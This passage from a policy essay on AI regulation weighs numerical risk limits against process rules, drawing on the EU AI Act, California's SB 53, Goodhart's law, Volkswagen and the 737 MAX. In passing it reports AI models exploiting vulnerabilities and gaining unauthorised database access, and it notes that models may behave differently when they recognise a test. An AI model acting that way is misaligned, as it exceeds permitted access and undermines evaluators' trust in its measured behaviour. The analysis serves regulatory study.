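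A more basic objection is that this kind of weighing is wrong when fundamental rights are at stake. The legal scholars Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave argue that rights violations don't fit neatly on a scale from trivial to serious. On this view, a court asks whether somebody violated a right, and a benefit to other people doesn't cancel the violation. Risk analysis, by contrast, tends to add up effects across society, so a good average can hide a severe injustice to a few people.

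If a hiring tool rejects 1 in 1,000 applicants because of their race, it discriminates against 100 people in a pool of 100,000. The employer can't excuse those rejections by showing that the tool saved money or found better staff for other jobs. A legal limit of 1 in 1,000 could look like permission to discriminate against those 100 people, which may be one reason lawmakers have avoided such numbers. Teichmann notes that the Act sets no numerical threshold for bias or invasions of privacy, and thinks systematic discrimination would probably count as unacceptable whatever its rate.

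The objection is a strong argument against treating a violation as lawful because it is rare, but a weaker one against setting a limit on the risk of violations. European law allows governments to restrict most rights when this is necessary and proportionate, except absolute ones such as the right not to be tortured. A rule that allowed no risk of discrimination would exclude every hiring method, including human recruiters. If recruiters rejected 1 in 100 applicants because of their race, using them instead of the tool would raise the number of victims from 100 to 1,000.

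A limit on how risky a product can be and still be sold also need not take away victims' right to sue. Someone injured by a car that meets every safety standard can still sue. Regulators could likewise ban the sale of hiring tools that discriminate more often than a set rate, while preserving the right to sue for every applicant whom a permitted tool rejects because of race.

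## Why do lawmakers choose process rules, and what goes wrong with numbers?

Once lawmakers decide which harms to prevent, they must choose what kind of rule to write. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by which stage of a company's work they target. A technology rule requires a factory to take specific steps, such as fitting a certain filter to its chimney. An output limit caps the pollution that leaves the chimney. A management rule, which is a type of process rule, requires the factory to study its own hazards and plan how to reduce them.

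### When a process rule makes sense

In Coglianese and Lazer's theory, the best type of rule depends on how easily the regulator can measure the harm and how similar the companies are.

| | Companies are alike and change slowly | Companies differ or change quickly |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is cheap to measure | Output limit or technology rule | Output limit |
| The harm is costly to measure | Technology rule | Process rule |

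Meat plant regulation is an example of the bottom right corner. American inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't detect bacteria. Plants also vary too much for one set of instructions to suit them all. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued rules that require each plant to map its production, find the points where it can control a hazard, set a limit at each point, and monitor the results. A plant that cooks ham might decide that every batch has to reach 70 °C. The rules therefore lead to many numerical limits, but each plant chooses its own, much as AI companies do under California's SB 53.

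A process rule lets the people who know most about the risks make the decisions. It also makes companies look for problems they would otherwise find too unprofitable to study, and some of the solutions may save them money. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals relies heavily on this effect. It requires companies to plan how to use less of the chemicals, but not to carry out the plan or publish it. Coglianese and Lazer warn that companies probably won't carry out costly plans in a way that serves public goals if the regulator can't make them take those goals seriously.

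Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply the theory to AI and conclude that it suits process rules, as meat plants do. Their examples of harm include a pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car in Arizona, a teenager's suicide after algorithms recommended posts about self-harm, and an experimental Amazon hiring tool that favoured men. Each harm would need a different measure. The technology also changes quickly, so *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls an audit before release "a moving target". Coglianese and Crum still accept performance tests for narrow uses such as automatic brakes, where regulators have set their firmest pass marks.

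The theory fits frontier models slightly less well because their developers resemble each other more than meat plants do. Only a few companies build these models, and *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing them, points out that their development follows a fairly standard sequence. The main reasons for a process rule are therefore that the harm is hard to measure and the technology changes quickly. Better tests would weaken the first reason.

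### How the EU divides the work

Since 1985, EU lawmakers have left the technical detail of product rules to standards bodies. Two of these, the private organisations CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee for AI in June 2021. The European Commission explained the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission asks for a standard, the committee drafts it, and officials check the result. If they approve it, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, which gives it legal effect. The Commission can reject a standard but has no power to write its technical content.

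This division of labour helps to explain why the AI Act uses phrases like "appropriate level of accuracy". Its drafters expected a standard to supply the detail. Under the Commission's checklist, such standards should have reproducible tests, wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements that concern the product and not the company's competence or resources. A standard that met these criteria could look quite like the refrigerator rule. But when about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025, they found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

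Work on the standards is late, and the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay. The subject may be part of the difficulty. Engineers can agree on how hot a plug may get, but they have no similar basis for agreeing on how often a hiring tool may discriminate. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that protecting fundamental rights through a product safety law might seem "a new challenge" for the people who write standards.

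In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to speed up all European standards, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). They would cut the average time from six years to four, set clearer deadlines, and clarify when the Commission may issue its own "common specifications" if a standard isn't ready. The Commission first requested AI standards in 2023. At the old average they would arrive in 2029, more than a year after the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems take effect, and at the new average they would arrive in 2027. Parliament and the member states still have to approve the proposal, so it may come too late for the first AI standards. (The standards bodies have finished one of them, EN 18286, on quality management.)

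Another dispute concerns who writes the standards. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the committee and that the public could not find out who employed its experts. The Commission replied that it held no record of their employers. It also argued that a 2024 court ruling on free access to harmonised standards doesn't cover drafts and minutes, because they are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

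The Commission responded to the charge of dominance by citing a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is some evidence against the complaint, but an "independent" expert may still advise companies, which is why the complainants wanted consultants to name their clients.

On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, published her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*. She found no maladministration, because the Commission supervises the process and reviews each standard before approving it. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency, and suggested how. Transparency would matter more if the standards contained numerical limits. If a committee decided how large a gap between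 men and women a hiring tool may show, job applicants would have good reason to ask whether its members worked for companies that sell such tools.

### Other pressures on lawmakers

El Filali and Bedar suggest that lawmakers may leave technical detail out of laws because they expect it to go out of date. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) warns that prescriptive rules for new technologies risk "freezing early assumptions into law". The worry is reasonable, since some AI benchmarks have lasted only months, but it applies only to numbers that a legislature alone can change. The Commission, for example, can already revise the AI Act's compute threshold without a new act of Parliament.

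Regulators also have few people to do the work. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers on the AI standards committee, and two are less active. The pool of outside experts is small too. Ziosi and others report that, since working on Carnegie's *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has moved to California's emergency services office, another to Anthropic, and an adviser to OpenAI.

To set a numerical limit, a regulator would need staff who can design tests, access to models before release, and enough computing power to run the tests. A process rule is cheaper for the regulator because companies do most of the work, but it saves less than it appears to. An official who receives a 300-page risk assessment needs nearly as much expertise to find its weak assumption as to run a test.

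Trade secrets make it harder to compare how companies measure risk. SB 53 lets developers redact their published safety frameworks to protect trade secrets or security, though they must keep the full versions for five years. Some of this secrecy protects the public, because a published test of whether a model can help with biological weapons could be useful to an attacker. But a regulator can't set a common limit without knowing how each company measured its risk, so it needs at least confidential access to that information.

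Industry lobbying has weakened some AI laws. Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047 before Governor Newsom vetoed it. The economist George Stigler argued that regulation often serves the companies it regulates, and AI is unlikely to be an exception.

There is weaker evidence that lobbying explains the lack of numerical limits. None of these bills contained a limit on the probability of harm, so lobbyists had none to remove. Companies also don't always prefer vague rules. American appliance makers asked for national energy limits in the 1980s after facing different limits in each state. A large AI company might likewise welcome an expensive test that its smaller rivals could not afford.

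Finally, lawmakers may fear choosing the wrong number. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller ones proved just as dangerous. In *AI's Risky Business*, Budish (2021) argues more broadly that computer scientists' desire for rules they can express in code pushes lawmakers towards a "false certainty". A number also determines which harms count and whose expertise matters. And since AI is "neither fixed in time nor place", a system that works well for one population may fail another.

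Suppose a law capped the error rate of face recognition at 1%. A system that failed 0.5% of the time for 90% of the population and 5.5% of the time for the other 10% would meet the limit exactly, even though it was eleven times as likely to fail people in the smaller group. A badly chosen number carries this risk, but the obvious remedy is a separate limit for each group, and a rule that required only "appropriate" accuracy might not reveal the gap at all.

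### Collecting the evidence first

Supporters of SB 53 answer many of these worries by putting disclosure first. Under their "trust but verify" approach, lawmakers use what companies disclose, and what the state's checks reveal, to write better rules later. Carnegie's report says that several risks have gone from hypothetical to documented in the year since the law passed. For example, AI models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The report recommends that California build on SB 53 by strengthening independent evaluation, ensuring that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that automates AI research.

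This is a sensible approach when regulators know little, but the law may not give them the evidence they need to set a limit. To calculate a rate, a regulator needs to know how often something went wrong and how often it could have. SB 53 requires developers to report critical incidents, but not how much people use their models. A company that reported four incidents in 10 billion conversations would have one-fifth the incident rate of a company that reported two in 1 billion, but it would look worse if the regulator saw only the incident counts.

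SB 53 also has no mechanism for turning evidence into a limit. Environmentalists could challenge the "no-standard standard" for appliances in court because energy law obliged the government to set limits that would save enough energy. Nobody could bring a similar case under SB 53, so a legislature could keep collecting reports indefinitely without setting a limit. *Certified Safe* argues that developers of the most capable models should instead have to wait to release them until they have demonstrated safety, as drug companies do.

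### Volkswagen and Goodhart's law

Numerical limits can fail badly, as they did with Volkswagen's diesel cars. American rules limited these cars to 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. Their software recognised laboratory tests and kept emissions within the limit, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times as much. According to Resources' *Measuring Fuel Economy and Emissions*, some of the engines couldn't meet the limit without losing performance. Volkswagen evaded it for seven years, as The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* recounts, and the scandal led to a judgment of $14.7 billion.

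American regulators had seen something similar before. In the 1990s, truck engines had to pass a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. The engines passed, but after a while on the road, their onboard computers allegedly changed the fuel mix in a way that made the engines more responsive but raised emissions, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. In 1998, the manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million, then the largest settlement the Environmental Protection Agency had ever collected, according to Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*. Regulators still went on approving diesel cars based on laboratory tests.

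These cases illustrate *Goodhart's law*, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed the original version in 1975, about attempts to steer the economy by controlling the money supply. Before there is a limit on a car's laboratory emissions, they are a fairly good guide to its emissions on the road, because the engine runs in much the same way in both places. Once a company needs a low laboratory figure to sell its cars, it has a reason to lower that figure without lowering emissions on the road, so the figure can become a worse guide to them.

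A company can meet a numerical limit without making its product safer in general, even if it commits no fraud. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous answers to 6% of the questions in an official test and the limit is 5%. Making the chatbot safer in general would cost $10 million. Training it on questions that resemble the official ones would cost $100,000 and also bring the score below 5%. The company might choose the cheaper method and sincerely believe it had improved the chatbot. A further problem with AI is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, even if nobody designed it to.

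Goodhart's law is stronger in some cases than in others. The energy use of refrigerators has been a target for about fifty years and is still a useful measure, because the laboratory test is close to ordinary use, cheating would save the manufacturer little, and the test procedure bans the most obvious trick. A limit is most vulnerable when improving the score costs much less than improving the product and regulators rarely check what happens outside the laboratory.

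### The 737 MAX and the assumptions behind a number

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a limit can fail when nobody can measure the regulated quantity directly. Boeing's safety analysis rated unwanted activation of the MAX's new flight-control software in normal flight as "major". A "catastrophic" rating would have made the limit 10,000 times stricter and ruled out a design in which one faulty sensor could trigger the software.

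The lower rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Federal guidance allowed manufacturers to assume a response in about four seconds. A congressional investigation later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had described the result as catastrophic. Boeing also hadn't simulated the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off, which the crews in both crashes had to deal with.

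After the first crash, in October 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix the worldwide fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over some 45 years, or about one every three years. It reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

Goodhart's law only partly explains this case, since the rating could have been an honest mistake. But Boeing had another target, sparing airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed that training, so it had a strong reason to treat the new software as a minor change.

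A limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe would create similar pressure to adjust assumptions. The company in the earlier example estimates a risk of 1 in 5,000, partly because it expects its monitoring to miss 1 catastrophic attempt in 50. If the limit were 1 in 10,000, the company could make the model safer, or it could re-examine the evidence and decide that the monitoring misses only 1 attempt in 200. The estimate would then fall to 1 in 20,000, and the model would comply without having changed.

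### Process rules fail too

Defenders of numerical limits can reply that the Volkswagen limit eventually worked. Once researchers had measured the exhaust on the road, Volkswagen could hardly argue that its cars complied when they emitted many times the legal amount. If the law had required only "appropriate" steps to reduce pollution, the company could have produced years of paperwork about its efforts. Regulators could also fix the test. From 2017 the EU added road tests for new types of car. At first it allowed diesels 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, to give manufacturers time and allow for measurement error, and later tightened the margin.

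A process can also test the wrong thing. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of a common drug after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested whether it was toxic. It contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people, many of them probably children, because doctors mainly prescribed it for children's sore throats. *Certified Safe* cites the case because it led Congress to require evidence of safety before a new drug went on sale.

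More often, a company sets up committees, documents and reviews that satisfy the regulator but hardly affect the risk. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) calls this "symbolic compliance". The danger is greater when companies judge their own work, as providers of most high-risk systems will under the AI Act. The 737 MAX also illustrates this danger. The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees, and in 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the new software.

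Vague duties are also hard to enforce. American officials showed that Galanz's refrigerators broke the law by measuring four of them. A European authority trying to show that a company's measures against discrimination were not "appropriate" would have to establish what a reasonable company would have done, probably with experts on both sides. An authority with a small staff may prefer to check that the documents exist, which encourages companies to concentrate on the documents.

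Process rules can still help. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found toxic air pollution was lower in states with planning laws, and foodborne illness fell after the meat rules, though they add that good results are "never guaranteed". They suggest that before the Arizona crash, which happened at night, an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing in the dark. That seems plausible, but a pass mark for detecting pedestrians at night would have required such testing even if no reviewer had thought to ask for it.

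### Rules that combine the two

Many regulators use both process rules and numerical limits, as in the American meat rules. Each plant wrote its own plan, and the government checked whether the plans worked by testing for salmonella against a limit. For ground beef, the limit was based on a national survey in which 7.5% of samples were contaminated. In 2001, a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not shut down a plant for exceeding the limit, because the bacteria might have been in the meat when the plant bought it. Companies that build products on another company's AI model could make the same argument, so a law would have to specify who is responsible for a bad result.

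A regulator can also add fixed rules for problems it already understands. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a law might require chatbots to refer users who ask about self-harm to a crisis line, while a broader process rule covers dangers nobody has foreseen. The crisis-line requirement would be easy to turn into a numerical threshold, such as a correct response in at least 99% of 1,000 test conversations.

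*Certified Safe* proposes setting requirements for one model at a time. A developer would need the regulator's permission before training a model above a compute threshold. During training, the regulator would specify what the model has to satisfy before release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each requirement. This process, modeled on how the FAA certifies new aircraft, would fix the pass marks before anyone saw the results and allow them to differ between models. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that writing a complete list of requirements and designing reliable experiments for them would be hard. It also cites American commercial aviation's record of only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, but that figure excludes the 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia.

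*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes that an AI system doing work that people already do should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Regulators could set minimum scores where they can measure performance objectively, as with medical scans. Elsewhere, human experts would judge the system's decisions as they judge their colleagues'. This standard gives courts a familiar test but offers little help with harms that no single human could cause.

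The most gradual design requires companies to measure and publish results before there is any limit, as American officials did with energy labels in the 1970s. A law could make every large developer run the same test each year, and require the regulator to set a limit after three years or explain publicly why it had not. Suppose ten companies published their failure rates, and eight were below 2% while the other two were at 5% and 9%. Eight companies would already meet a 2% limit, so the other two would find it hard to argue that it was unachievable.

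Publishing the scores would immediately put some of the same pressure on companies as a limit would, because no company wants to come last in a public ranking. From the first year, the regulator would therefore need to keep the questions secret and compare the scores with failures in ordinary use. If a company's score improved from 9% to 2% while its users reported as many dangerous answers as before, the regulator would have reason to doubt the test before any company's right to sell a model depended on it.
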